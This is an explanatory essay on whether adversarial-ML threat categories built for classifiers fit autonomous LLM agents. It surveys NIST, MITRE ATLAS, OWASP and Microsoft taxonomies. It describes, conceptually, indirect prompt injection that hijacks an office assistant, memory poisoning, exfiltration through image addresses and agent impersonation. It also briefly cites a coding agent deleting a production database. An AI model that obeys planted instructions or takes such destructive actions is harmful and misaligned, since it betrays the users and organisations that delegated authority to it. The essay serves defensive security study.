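# How threat categories built for classifiers break down for autonomous multi-step agents

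## What the classifier threat categories are, and what an agent adds

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. The field developed around spam filters, intrusion detectors and image recognisers, which are all classifiers. A classifier is a program that takes in one item, such as an email or a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers sorted the attacks on classifiers into categories, chiefly evasion, poisoning and a family of privacy attacks that includes inversion. Security teams use an ordered list of such categories, called a threat taxonomy, to decide what to test and defend.

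Many AI systems are now agents, which are language models run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending a message, then software carries it out and returns the result as the model's next input. A task may take dozens of steps, and the agent may save notes for later tasks or pass part of the work to another agent. Security researchers disagree about whether categories designed for classifiers can also sort the threats to agents, and the disagreement is hard to follow without exact definitions both of the attacks on classifiers and of the agent's loop.

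### Five attacks on a classifier

A trained classifier f takes an input x and returns a label f(x). If x is an image, it is a list of n pixel values, each between 0 and 1.

Evasion means altering an input at deployment so that the trained model gives the wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed it as a search for the smallest change r that moves an image to a label l of the attacker's choosing:

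minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of r, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. An attacker who does not care which wrong label comes out needs only f(x + r) ≠ f(x). In the classic example, Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, had labelled correctly, and found changes too small to notice that made it label each one "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065. Many of their altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different data.

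Why should so small a change be enough? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that starts from the simplest model, a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the attacker may shift each input by at most ε, and shifts each one in the direction that its weight favours. If the average size of a weight is v, the sum moves by ε·v·n. The limit ε stays fixed while n can be enormous. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum moves by 7, and no single pixel looks any different. Neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, with a change of

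η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the training loss (a measure of how wrong the model is), θ stands for the model's weights, y is the correct label, and the gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which each pixel raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, this one-step method drove the error rate of one simple classifier to 99.9%. A stronger network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, and training a network of that kind on such examples brought the figure down to 17.9%. Researchers still work on the problem: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a picture of a panda and a near-identical twin that the network labels as something else.

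Evasion outside the laboratory is cruder. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. The researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, apparently without using optimisation. The evasion category therefore covers any deliberate alteration that produces the wrong label, including those made without optimisation.

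Poisoning means corrupting the data or weights from which a model learns. SpamBayes, a spam filter, scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph et al., 2011) describes an attacker who sends emails containing an entire dictionary. Once the filter has learned from these emails as spam, every word in the dictionary counts against any message that contains it. The filter then blocks so much legitimate mail that the user turns it off. A focused version blocks one expected email, such as a customer's order to a competitor, and the attacker only has to guess the words in it. In a backdoor attack, a later variant, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels, so that the trained classifier gives the chosen label to anything that carries the patch. The patch must also appear at deployment,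 so the attacker needs to influence both the training data and the later inputs.

In an inversion attack, the attacker starts with no private data, only access to f, and searches for an input that the model assigns to a given class as confidently as possible. If the model recognises faces and each class is a person, the search can produce an approximate portrait of someone whose photographs were in the training set. Vassilev and colleagues note that inversion yields something that resembles the training images but does not recover the images themselves. Related attacks infer a single sensitive attribute of a record, such as a diagnosis, when the attacker already knows the rest of it.

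A membership inference attack tries to determine only whether a particular record was in the training set. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so a common test marks a record (x, y) as a member if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold, often the average loss on training examples. The standard example is a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

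In model extraction, the attacker wants the model, not the data. The first demonstrations were against online services that sold predictions. One of the models they targeted was logistic regression. For an input x, the service returns a probability p, and ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b, where w holds the n weights and b is a constant. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for w and b. Large neural networks are harder to recover exactly, so an attacker usually settles for a copy that performs about as well. Attackers often use the copy to plan evasion, which is easier when they have a model's weights.

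The distinctions matter because different attacks need different defences. Differential privacy, a training method that adds calibrated noise, limits what anyone can learn about a single record, which weakens both reconstruction and membership inference. It gives no guarantee against extraction, because it protects the training data, not the model.

### From three axes to five

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed the scheme that later work extended. Their example was an intrusion detector, a program that labels each network event as normal or as an intrusion. They sorted attacks along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory ones, which probe the finished model. Specificity runs from targeted attacks, which focus on one particular case, to indiscriminate ones, which accept any case. The third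 axis is the type of security violation. An integrity attack gets a harmful item through, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. Taking the two ends of each axis gives eight kinds of attack. For example, sending variants of an exploit until any of them gets past the detector is exploratory, indiscriminate and aimed at integrity. Barreno and colleagues reserved the word "attack" for attempts against the learner and used "intrusion" for attempts against the computers it guards.

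Five years later Huang and colleagues, a group that overlapped heavily with the first, kept the three axes and added privacy as a type of violation, which made room for attacks that extract confidential information from a model's answers. The literature then grew very fast. By July 2024 Vassilev and colleagues could count more than 11,000 papers since 2021, and their taxonomy sorts attacks along five axes, essentially the ones that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) had used in the previous edition:

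- the type of system, either predictive (classifiers and their relatives) or generative (models that produce text, images or other content);
- the stage of the life cycle at which the attack takes place, mainly training or deployment;
- the attacker's goal, which is to break availability, integrity or privacy or, for generative systems, to get round restrictions on misuse;
- the attacker's capability, such as control over training data, over inputs or over the model's parameters, or merely permission to send queries;
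- the attacker's knowledge, from everything about the system ("white-box") to almost nothing ("black-box").

Specificity has dropped out as an axis and survives in the names of subclasses such as targeted poisoning. On the NIST axes the five classic attacks fall out like this:

| Attack | Stage | Goal | Capability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity: a wrong label | Control of the input, with queries if the model is unknown |
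| Poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | Control of some training data, or of the model |
| Inversion | Deployment | Privacy of the training data | Queries |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy of the training data | Queries |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy of the model | Queries |

The table has no column for the attacker's knowledge because it varies within each row. Researchers also make their most generous assumptions about this knowledge. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early study of a standard type of classifier, assumes the attacker knows both the learning algorithm and the training data. The second assumption is generally unrealistic, but it gives a worst case against which to measure a defence.

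### Five assumptions in the rules of the game

Huang and colleagues also modeled the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker chooses one procedure for tampering with the training data and another for tampering with the evaluation data, though either procedure may do nothing. The algorithm learns a function f from the training data. An evaluator then compares f(x) with the true label y for each pair (x, y) in the evaluation data.

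These rules depend on five assumptions. Huang and colleagues had little reason to state them, because all five are close to true for a spam filter.

The filter f gives one output for each input. The evaluator scores each input-output pair separately, and f's output for one email doesn't change the wording of the next. An attacker may study the outputs and adapt, but that adaptation isn't part of how the filter works.

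The assumption that training and deployment are separate was never quite true. Barreno and colleagues already pointed out that a system that keeps learning in use lets an adversary shape it. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with a network monitor that retrained every week. The attacker adds a little meaningless traffic, the monitor classifies most of it as normal and learns from it, and the next week it lets somewhat more through. Even one week of added traffic, enough to raise the average by 10%, increased the share of later attacks that the monitor missed from 3.67% to 28%. A better-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Tay updated itself on its conversations, and users corrupted it in less than a day, so Microsoft took it down. Yet even in these systems, an analyst can identify the update that changed the model and classify what happened there as poisoning.

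The classifier threat categories assume an outside attacker. Huang and colleagues assumed opponents who could add malicious items but not tamper with legitimate ones, and left insiders to future work. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy excludes failures that arise from design flaws without any adversary.

"Wrong output" is well defined. The game needs a true label y for every input, and evasion also needs x + r to have the same true label as x. This is easy to justify for images. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that ordinary digital images use 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, which means a classifier should not respond to a change that small. Text is harder because it has no continuous scale, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

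The evaluator marks the answers of a single model, f, even when other models or participants are involved. For example, an attacker may train a substitute model to practise on, or many participants may train a model together in federated learning.

### The agent loop

An agent works in steps, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The observation oₜ is what the model newly receives at step t: a user's request, the text of a web page, an error message. The memory Mₜ is whatever the agent has stored to outlast the current session. Given these and the history of the run so far, the model picks an action aₜ:

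aₜ ∼ π( · | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, Mₜ)

The letter π stands for the model with its weights fixed, and the sign ∼ means that it draws the action from a probability distribution, so that the same history can lead to different actions on different days. Some actions are plain text for the user. Others are tool calls, which the surrounding software executes in the environment: the mailbox, the file store, the web. If sₜ is the state of that environment, executing the action changes it and returns a tool result rₜ:

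(sₜ₊₁, rₜ) = E(sₜ, aₜ)

The result, along with anything else that has arrived in the meantime, becomes the next observation oₜ₊₁. An action can also write to memory, in which case Mₜ₊₁ differs from Mₜ. A run of k steps leaves behind a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions:

τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₖ, aₖ)

In this notation, a classifier is a special case with k = 1, no memory, and an action that is only a label. The loop matches Vassilev and colleagues' description of an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output and feeds the result into the next prompt.

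### An office assistant

An employee of a trading company might run an assistant on her work account. It reads her email and the shared files, keeps notes between sessions, and can send messages in her name. It can also hand tasks to a second agent that searches the company's records and drafts documents.

On Monday she asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question about delivery dates. Her request is o₁. The assistant opens the inbox (a₁) and gets the supplier's email (o₂), then opens the delivery schedule (a₂) and gets its contents (o₃). It asks the second agent for a list of late orders (a₃) and gets it (o₄). It sends the supplier a reply (a₄), gets confirmation that the message was sent (o₅), and saves a note that this supplier likes answers copied to its warehouse (a₅). The note is still in memory when she opens a new session on Thursday. Nothing has gone wrong in this trajectory,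 but already none of the five assumptions quite fits it.

Actions and tool results undermine the pairing of one input with one output. The assistant saw the delivery schedule at step 3 because it chose to open it at step 2, so its inputs depend on its earlier outputs. It is also no longer obvious what x and f(x) refer to. The input might be the supplier's email or everything the model has read by step 4, and the output might be the reply or all five actions. To apply the evasion formula, an analyst has to choose among these and define what counts as a small change to an email. Actions also blur Barreno's line between attack and intrusion. Fooling a spam filter puts a bad message in the inbox, where the harm still depends on what a person does next. When an attacker fools the assistant, a program with access to its user's mail and files acts on the mistake.

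An agent's memory complicates the separation of training from deployment. The model's weights are the same on Thursday as on Monday, so by the usual definition it has learned nothing, but its behaviour has changed, and the next reply to this supplier will probably go to the warehouse too. Tay changed because its software updated the model itself, whereas here the change is in a text file that the model reads. Researchers call attacks that exploit this kind of memory "memory poisoning".

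Observations complicate the idea of an outside attacker. The employee's request, a colleague's comments in a shared file and a stranger's email all reach the model as text in the same history. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, because it lets someone who controls only a document give what looks like an order. The supplier is a legitimate correspondent but would become an attacker by adding one sentence to an ordinary message. There may also be no attacker. If the assistant misjudged the request and attached the company's price list to its reply, the harm to the company would be the same as if the supplier had tricked the assistant into sending it.

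It is also unclear what "wrong" means for a trajectory. Step 2 has no single correct action. Opening the schedule and searching for the supplier's earlier emails were both sensible options, and many different trajectories would have satisfied the employee. Whether attaching the price list is an error depends on what she had authorised, who was asking and what the assistant had read by then. If a label exists, it applies to τ together with her wishes, which she may never have put into words.

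The hand-off at step 3 makes it unclear how many models there are. The assistant's action a₃ is the second agent's first observation, and the second agent's final answer returns as o₄. Each agent has its own trajectory and may have its own memory and permissions, but both may run on the same weights. In that case, there is one model if we count by parameters and two if we count by what each agent can read and do. The game that Huang and colleagues described has no rule for choosing between these counts.

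## The view that the old categories can be extended to agents

An agent fits none of the classifier's five assumptions exactly, but those assumptions describe an experimental set-up, and a category can still apply outside the set-up it came from. NIST and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, take roughly this position. Both maintain well-known public catalogues of attacks on AI, and both have dealt with agents mainly by widening definitions and adding entries to existing structures.

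### Goals that apply to any system

Availability, integrity and privacy (usually called confidentiality elsewhere in security) are older concerns than machine learning. The owner of a payroll database wants it to be running on payday, to hold the right figures and to keep them from outsiders. These goals don't depend on how the database works, so they should apply to an agent too.

Suppose the supplier's email to the office assistant contains hidden instructions. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read. The instructions might stop the assistant from using its search tool, so that it can't find the delivery schedule for the employee (availability). They might make it misreport the supplier's terms to her (integrity) or forward her mail to a stranger (privacy). Vassilev and colleagues describe versions of all three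 attacks against chatbots and email programs. In misuse, the fourth attacker goal they list, the attacker is usually the user, such as an employee who coaxes the assistant into writing something its owner has tried to block.

Vassilev and colleagues barely changed the definition of integrity to cover generative systems. They define an integrity violation in a predictive system as interference that makes the system misperform and produce "predictions" that suit the attacker, and for a generative system they replace "predictions" with "output". They changed the definition of privacy more. Besides the training data and the model itself, it now covers any sensitive material a generative system can access while it runs, such as the documents it searches.

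Indirect prompt injection also fits clearly into the life cycle, since it happens at deployment, through the input. Evasion requires control of a classifier's input. The generative half of the NIST taxonomy instead lists "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will read. For a system that fetches its own inputs, these two capabilities are much the same.

Grouping attacks by the attacker's goal separates kinds of harm better than it separates kinds of attack. In the 2025 index, Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, with the same identifying number each time, and they list prompt injection in general under all four goals. A tester who learns that an agent is open to injection therefore still has to test for every kind of harm. The list for classifiers already has this kind of overlap, since it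 puts clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples but cannot choose their labels, under both availability and integrity.

### Counting the whole trajectory as the output

Goals alone don't settle what x and f(x) are when an agent takes twenty steps. A defender of the old categories can answer by treating the whole run as one evaluation of the function. The input x is then the user's request u together with the content d that the attacker has planted in the environment, both present at the start, and the output f(x) is the trajectory τ. On this view, the steps in between are internal to the function, like the intermediate layers of an image network, so it no longer matters that the agent's third input depended on its second action.

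The attacker wants τ to fall in some set B of trajectories, for example all those in which the company's price list goes to an outsider. The attack is then a search:

choose d ∈ D to maximise Pr[τ ∈ B | u, d]

The set B replaces the label l in Szegedy and colleagues' formula, and D, which is everything the attacker can write, replaces the limit on the size of r. The probability appears because the model samples its actions.

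An altered image either fools a given classifier or doesn't, but because of that randomness, a planted email might hijack the assistant in one run out of twenty. The natural measure is therefore the attack success rate, here 5%. An attacker can make up for a low rate by trying repeatedly. If ten such emails lead to ten independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

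The formula can work without a size limit, although its absence looks like a more serious loss. With images, keeping r small guaranteed that the right label stayed the same. With the assistant, the right action stays the same however long or strange the supplier's email is, because the employee's request has not changed and the supplier had no authority to change it. She never asked for the price list to go to a stranger. The formula therefore needs no measure of similarity, but it works only if the evaluator knows who may give the agent instructions, which evasion research on images never had to consider.

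The argument works best for targeted attacks, because the attacker's aim defines B. The untargeted version of evasion, f(x + r) ≠ f(x), does not extend well to agents. Two harmless runs of the same request may differ, so a difference does not show that an attack succeeded, and the evaluator would need the full set of trajectories that the employee would accept. Scoring only complete runs also means that the evaluator reaches a verdict after the harm has occurred.

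### Attacks on game-playing programs

Researchers were attacking programs that act in sequence well before language-model agents became common. In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward, and it runs in the same kind of loop as an agent. In a summary of its taxonomy, NIST lists attacks on reinforcement learning among those the taxonomy covers.

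In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Sandy Huang and colleagues applied the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues to the frames of Atari video games. The method needs a correct label, and a move in Pong doesn't have one, so they treated the trained policy's preferred action as correct and altered each frame to make that action less likely. Changes too small for a person to notice cut the policies' scores sharply, in many cases even when the attacker had no access to the policy. Each alteration was ordinary evasion, but the damage appeared in the game score, which is a property of the trajectory.

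In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues studied an attacker that could not alter pixels and controlled only a second simulated body in the victim's arena. The attacker learned how to move by playing against a victim whose policy stayed fixed. In one game, the victim had to run past the other body to reach a finish line. The attacker learned to win by collapsing on the ground in odd postures, without blocking the way, and the victim often fell over. The victim did much better when the researchers hid the attacker's position from it, so the postures worked through what the victim observed.

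This is closer to the supplier's situation, because the supplier cannot edit the assistant's inputs at will but can send emails, read the replies and write again. The planted content d becomes a strategy α, a rule for what to write next given what has happened so far, and the attacker chooses α to maximise Pr[τ ∈ B | u, α]. The formula then also covers an attacker who adapts during a run.

The two studies make it hard to argue that the evasion category fails when decisions come in sequence. They are less useful for addressing the lack of a correct label. A game's designers decide in advance how it is scored or won, but nobody has defined a score for answering a supplier's email.

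### NIST's taxonomy before and after its turn to agents

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues covered agents in two paragraphs and described security research on them as being at an early stage. They wrote that agents can be vulnerable to many of the attacks they had already described for generative systems, including direct and indirect prompt injection. Tools add to the risk because a hijacked agent can run arbitrary code or send data out of its environment. On this account, agents make existing kinds of attack more damaging but don't create new ones.

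The same edition introduced an index that numbers every attack, which NIST presented as a way to define attacks more finely. The entry "compromising connected resources", which Vassilev and colleagues put under privacy, tests the extension most directly. Their examples are an email program that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, and a system that sends a user's uploaded files to an attacker in a web request. Both are leaks, so they belong under privacy, but the entry's name covers other attacks too. If the hidden paragraph makes the assistant pay a false invoice through a connected payment system, no private information leaks. That case belongs under integrity, where Vassilev and colleagues discuss agents that carry out an attacker's task instead of the user's, or alongside it. An incident team would then have to look in two places for attacks that use the same weakness and the same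 kind of access.

In the index, data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning and membership inference appear under the same numbers in the lists for predictive and generative systems. Evasion and reconstruction, the family that includes inversion, appear only in the predictive list, although the generative list has an entry for extracting data. NIST's summary of the taxonomy, however, names evasion among the attacks on generative AI. The simplest explanation is that prompt injection serves the same purpose in generative systems as evasion does in predictive ones. If so, the goals and life-cycle stages carry over to generative systems more completely than the attack names do.

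Defences carry over even less well. Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues found helped against altered digits, has a counterpart for injected instructions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no current measure protects against every technique. Designers may therefore assume that injections will sometimes work, and limit the damage. They can split a job among several models with different permissions, or let a model deal with untrusted sources only through a narrow interface. Both are ordinary ideas in computer security, but a designer who thought of injection purely as evasion, a fault in how the model reads its input, would have no particular reason to use them.

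On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and four of the five colleagues who co-wrote the 2025 edition published a draft successor. It belongs to a new series of documents in which "SI", for "super intelligence", replaces "AI". According to the announcement from NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them. It has one index for attacks on SI in general and a new one for attacks on agentic SI.

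NIST's draft keeps the hierarchy of the 2025 edition and describes it in nearly the same words. The keywords that Vassilev and colleagues attached to the draft are also unchanged. They include "evasion", "data poisoning" and "chatbot", but not "agent". Keywords are weak evidence, since authors often copy them from one edition to the next. The retained hierarchy is better evidence that NIST thinks agents need their own list of attacks but not their own principles for sorting them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026, so the list may still change.

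### How MITRE's catalogue grew

MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020) lists tactics and techniques. Tactics are an intruder's goals during an operation, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out, and techniques are the ways of achieving them. Fourteen of the sixteen tactics correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on one.

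This gives ATLAS two advantages with agents. Its tactics already describe an attack as an operation with many steps rather than a single input. It also includes conventional intrusion techniques, tagged "Enterprise", whereas Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional security taxonomies. When a planted email leads an agent to run a hostile command on a company server, an analyst can record both the email and the command in ATLAS. However, the steps in the catalogue are the attacker's. If the agent takes twenty steps of its own after reading the email, the analyst can record their order only as a series of things the attacker did.

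MITRE extended the catalogue in several ways, including by broadening some old entries. One from 2021, on attackers who flood a system with junk data so that analysts waste time on false alarms, now also covers flooding an agent's human reviewers with actions to approve. Another 2021 entry, cost harvesting, covers running up a victim's computing bill. In March 2026 MITRE added a version of it for agents, in which the attacker gets an agent to make expensive tool calls or to delegate tasks to itself in a loop.

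Other additions have no obvious precedent among attacks on classifiers. MITRE added prompt injection in October 2023 and a "triggered" form in November 2025, for instructions that stay dormant in the victim's environment until an action or event sets them off. In October 2025 it added a tactic for moving from one system to another, and noted that agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account. An entry from July 2026 covers tampering with the prompt templates packaged in a model's file. Such tampering can plant lasting instructions without changing the model's weights, and MITRE placed it under the 2021 heading for manipulating a model.

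Each technique carries tags for the systems it applies to (predictive, generative or agentic) and a maturity rating. "Feasible" means that research has shown the technique can work, "demonstrated" that someone has made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. In the 2026.07 release of the data, some of the entries closest to the classic attacks, and some of the newer ones, compare as follows:

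| Technique in ATLAS | Added | Systems | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft adversarial data (the preparation for evasion) | 2021 | Predictive | Realized |
| Training data poisoning | 2021 | Predictive, generative, agentic | Realized |
| Invert AI model | 2021 | Predictive, generative, agentic | Feasible |
| Infer training data membership | 2021 | Predictive, generative, agentic | Feasible |
| Extract AI model | 2021 | Predictive, generative, agentic | Realized |
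| Prompt injection, direct | 2023 | Generative, agentic | Realized |
| Prompt injection, indirect | 2023 | Generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
| Prompt injection, triggered | 2025 | Agentic | Demonstrated |
| Agentic resource consumption | 2026 | Agentic | Feasible |

The split resembles the one in NIST's index. Poisoning and the privacy attacks extend to agents, while crafting adversarial data remains limited to predictive systems. MITRE's definition does not require that limit. It describes adversarial data as inputs modified to cause the attacker's desired effect in the target model, and adds that it may not matter whether a human would notice the change. An email with a hidden paragraph fits this definition. MITRE could have extended the old technique to cover such emails, but it created a new one instead.

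Each technique has one maturity rating for all the systems it applies to, so the rating of a technique tagged "agentic" may not reflect attacks on agents. Training data poisoning has that tag and is rated "realized", but the real attack behind the rating may have involved a spam filter or a chatbot. For inversion, the tag records a judgement that the attack could apply to agents, and the rating is the lowest of the three.

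The networking company Cisco is less satisfied with extending the categories this way. Its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes MITRE's ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the lists from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, as valuable but as covering "only slices" of the threats. Cisco was introducing its own framework, so it had a reason to find gaps in the others. The complaint is a fair description, since NIST and MITRE draw their boundaries in different places. It is weaker as an argument against extension, because maintainers can fill a gap by adding an entry, as MITRE has done repeatedly.

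### Whether the problems are still well defined

A deeper objection is that the old names may stay in use while the problems they refer to are no longer well defined. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins with the classic problem, which was simple to define. An attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255, and the attack was measured by the share of images the model got wrong. A decade of work still left this problem largely unsolved.

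With language models, they argue, neither half of that description holds. "Harmful" output has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge it. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. A defence that used the same judge internally to block bad answers would automatically get a perfect score. There is also no agreed limit on the attacker's input, though some inputs plainly shouldn't count. If a user types in a harmful text and the model repeats it on request, that reveals no new weakness.

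Some of the classic categories also lose precision. Membership inference needs a training set with clear boundaries, but as Rando and colleagues point out, a model might know much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and fan discussions without any training on the book. Poisoning used to target one training stage and one output label. Now the attacker can act at any of several stages, a later stage may overwrite the effect, and the aim may be as loosely defined as spreading misinformation.

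If this is right, the categories lose much of their usefulness when they are extended to agents, even though their names stay the same. With classifiers, researchers could compare two defences against evasion because they agreed on what the attacker could do and what counted as success.

The best reply starts from an alternative view in Rando and colleagues' appendix, that the limit on pixel changes was always a simplified stand-in for real attacks. Researchers studied it because it was hard enough to drive progress and because a system that failed there could hardly be secure elsewhere. The attackers who evaded the phishing detector by cropping and blurring ignored this limit. The precision therefore came from a test that researchers chose, and they can choose equally narrow tests for newer systems, for example by allowing the attacker only a fixed-length prefix.

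This reply is stronger for agents than for chatbots because agents use tools. Rando and colleagues concede that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, such as getting an agent to send an email without authorisation, and that an evaluator can measure success directly. AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents, works this way, and two of the paper's four authors helped to build it. In such a test, B is the set of runs that leave the environment in the state the attacker wanted, and a program can check for that state without anyone having to judge whether a piece of text is harmful.

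The reply gives less guidance on how hard testers should try. Rando and colleagues note that people still write most injections by hand and that testers often cannot see an agent's intermediate outputs, so it is hard to improve an attack step by step. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the testers ran out of ideas. New tasks take a lot of work to build, and simulated offices leave out much of what real ones contain. The evaluator also has to specify B before the test begins. A check for emails to the attacker's address would miss an assistant that leaked the same price list through the address of an image it was told to display, a route that Vassilev and colleagues also mention.

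## The view that agents need threat categories of their own

The assistant sends the price list out of the company with permissions that the employee gave it, whichever route the list takes. People who want new threat categories for agents start from this delegated authority, which a spam filter lacks. An attacker tries to exploit it by changing the agent's goal, plan or choice of tool, which can work without any single prediction being wrong.

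Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes agents' failures as bad outcomes and only rarely "bad output." An agent can work as designed and still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve, because someone set its permissions too broadly or left its limits unclear. A tester who looks only for errors in the model would have no reason to check those permissions or limits.

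OWASP and Microsoft have each written a separate list of threats to agents, though they are not strictly rivals to NIST. Vassilev, the first author of NIST's taxonomy, sits on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list, and so do two members of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The three organisations probably disagree more about how to organise a catalogue of attacks than about which attacks exist.

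### The OWASP list

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after work by more than 100 contributors. In the launch statement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario wrote, "Once AI began taking actions, the nature of security changed forever." A month later, Sotiropoulos (2026) explained how each entry works in *Agentic Security*. The right-hand column below gives each entry's nearest older counterpart, from attacks on classifiers where one exists and otherwise from ordinary software security.

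| Entry | How it works | Nearest older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker hides text in an email, a document or another agent's output, and the agent adopts the attacker's aim | Classifiers: evasion |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | Ambiguous or planted input leads an agent to use permitted tools in a harmful way or a harmful order | Software: abuse of legitimate system tools |
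| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Credentials pass from one task or agent to another, and someone with less authority gets the use of them | Software: privilege escalation |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An agent loads a third-party tool, prompt or agent while running, and a tampered one changes its behaviour | Classifiers: poisoning through tampered data or models |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | An attacker's text leads an agent to write or run harmful code | Software: code injection |
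| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | An attacker gets false content into an agent's memory, reference documents or current context, and the agent later relies on it | Classifiers: poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents don't check who sent a message, so an attacker can forge, alter or replay one | Software: message spoofing |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One agent's error becomes the next agent's input, and each action adds to the harm | None |
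| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves a harmful action because the agent's explanation sounds authoritative | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent that has drifted from its purpose, or that an attacker has compromised, keeps acting on its own | None |

Only three entries come from attacks on classifiers. Four come from ordinary software security, which fits the argument about delegated authority because programs with too much authority were a problem long before machine learning.

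The last three have no classifier counterpart because the old game could not represent them. Its evaluator scored each answer separately, so one error could not cause another. In Sotiropoulos's example of a cascade, an agent that monitors a network mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, other agents accept the alert, and they shut down systems that were not under threat. The game also did not include a person whom the model could mislead. In Sotiropoulos's example of trust exploitation, an assistant tells a finance worker that a payment meets company policy, but an attacker has corrupted the memory it used for the check. MITRE's older entry on flooding analysts with false alarms is the closest match to trust exploitation, but that attack wears people out rather than persuading them. Rogue agents may involve no attacker, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database.

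These three entries are new to machine learning security but less new to security in general. Sotiropoulos compares a rogue agent to an insider threat. The three entries also had less evidence behind them at first. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues launched the list, they named a real incident or demonstration for six of the ten entries, but rogue agents was the only one of the last three to have one.

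Testing them is difficult too. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), which applies the list to a single coding agent, leaves out rogue agents because they require an agent to operate undetected for a long time, and trust exploitation because a lone researcher can't reliably simulate being deceived by the agent under test. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates OWASP's wider set of documents on agents strongest on memory poisoning, tool supply chains, messages between agents and approval workflows. Of these, only approval workflows bear directly on trust exploitation.

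### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's red team published the first version of its taxonomy in April 2025, before OWASP's list existed. Microsoft says the team drew on attacks against the company's own agents, reviews by other groups in the company and interviews with outside developers. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, divides 27 failure modes into security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, and safety failures, which usually harm users or society. It also separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones that agents make more likely or more damaging.

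Bryan and colleagues classed ten of the 27 failures as novel. The six novel security failures all occur mainly in systems of several agents. In agent impersonation, for example, an attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one, and the workflow sends the real agent's work to the impostor. They classed indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and the bypass of human approval as "existing". But they were comparing agents with other generative AI, such as chatbots, so an "existing" failure may have had no place in a taxonomy for classifiers.

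Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced version 2 of the taxonomy in June 2026, after a year of tests on deployed agents. Version 2 added seven failure modes, three of which need exact definitions because their names are easy to apply too broadly.

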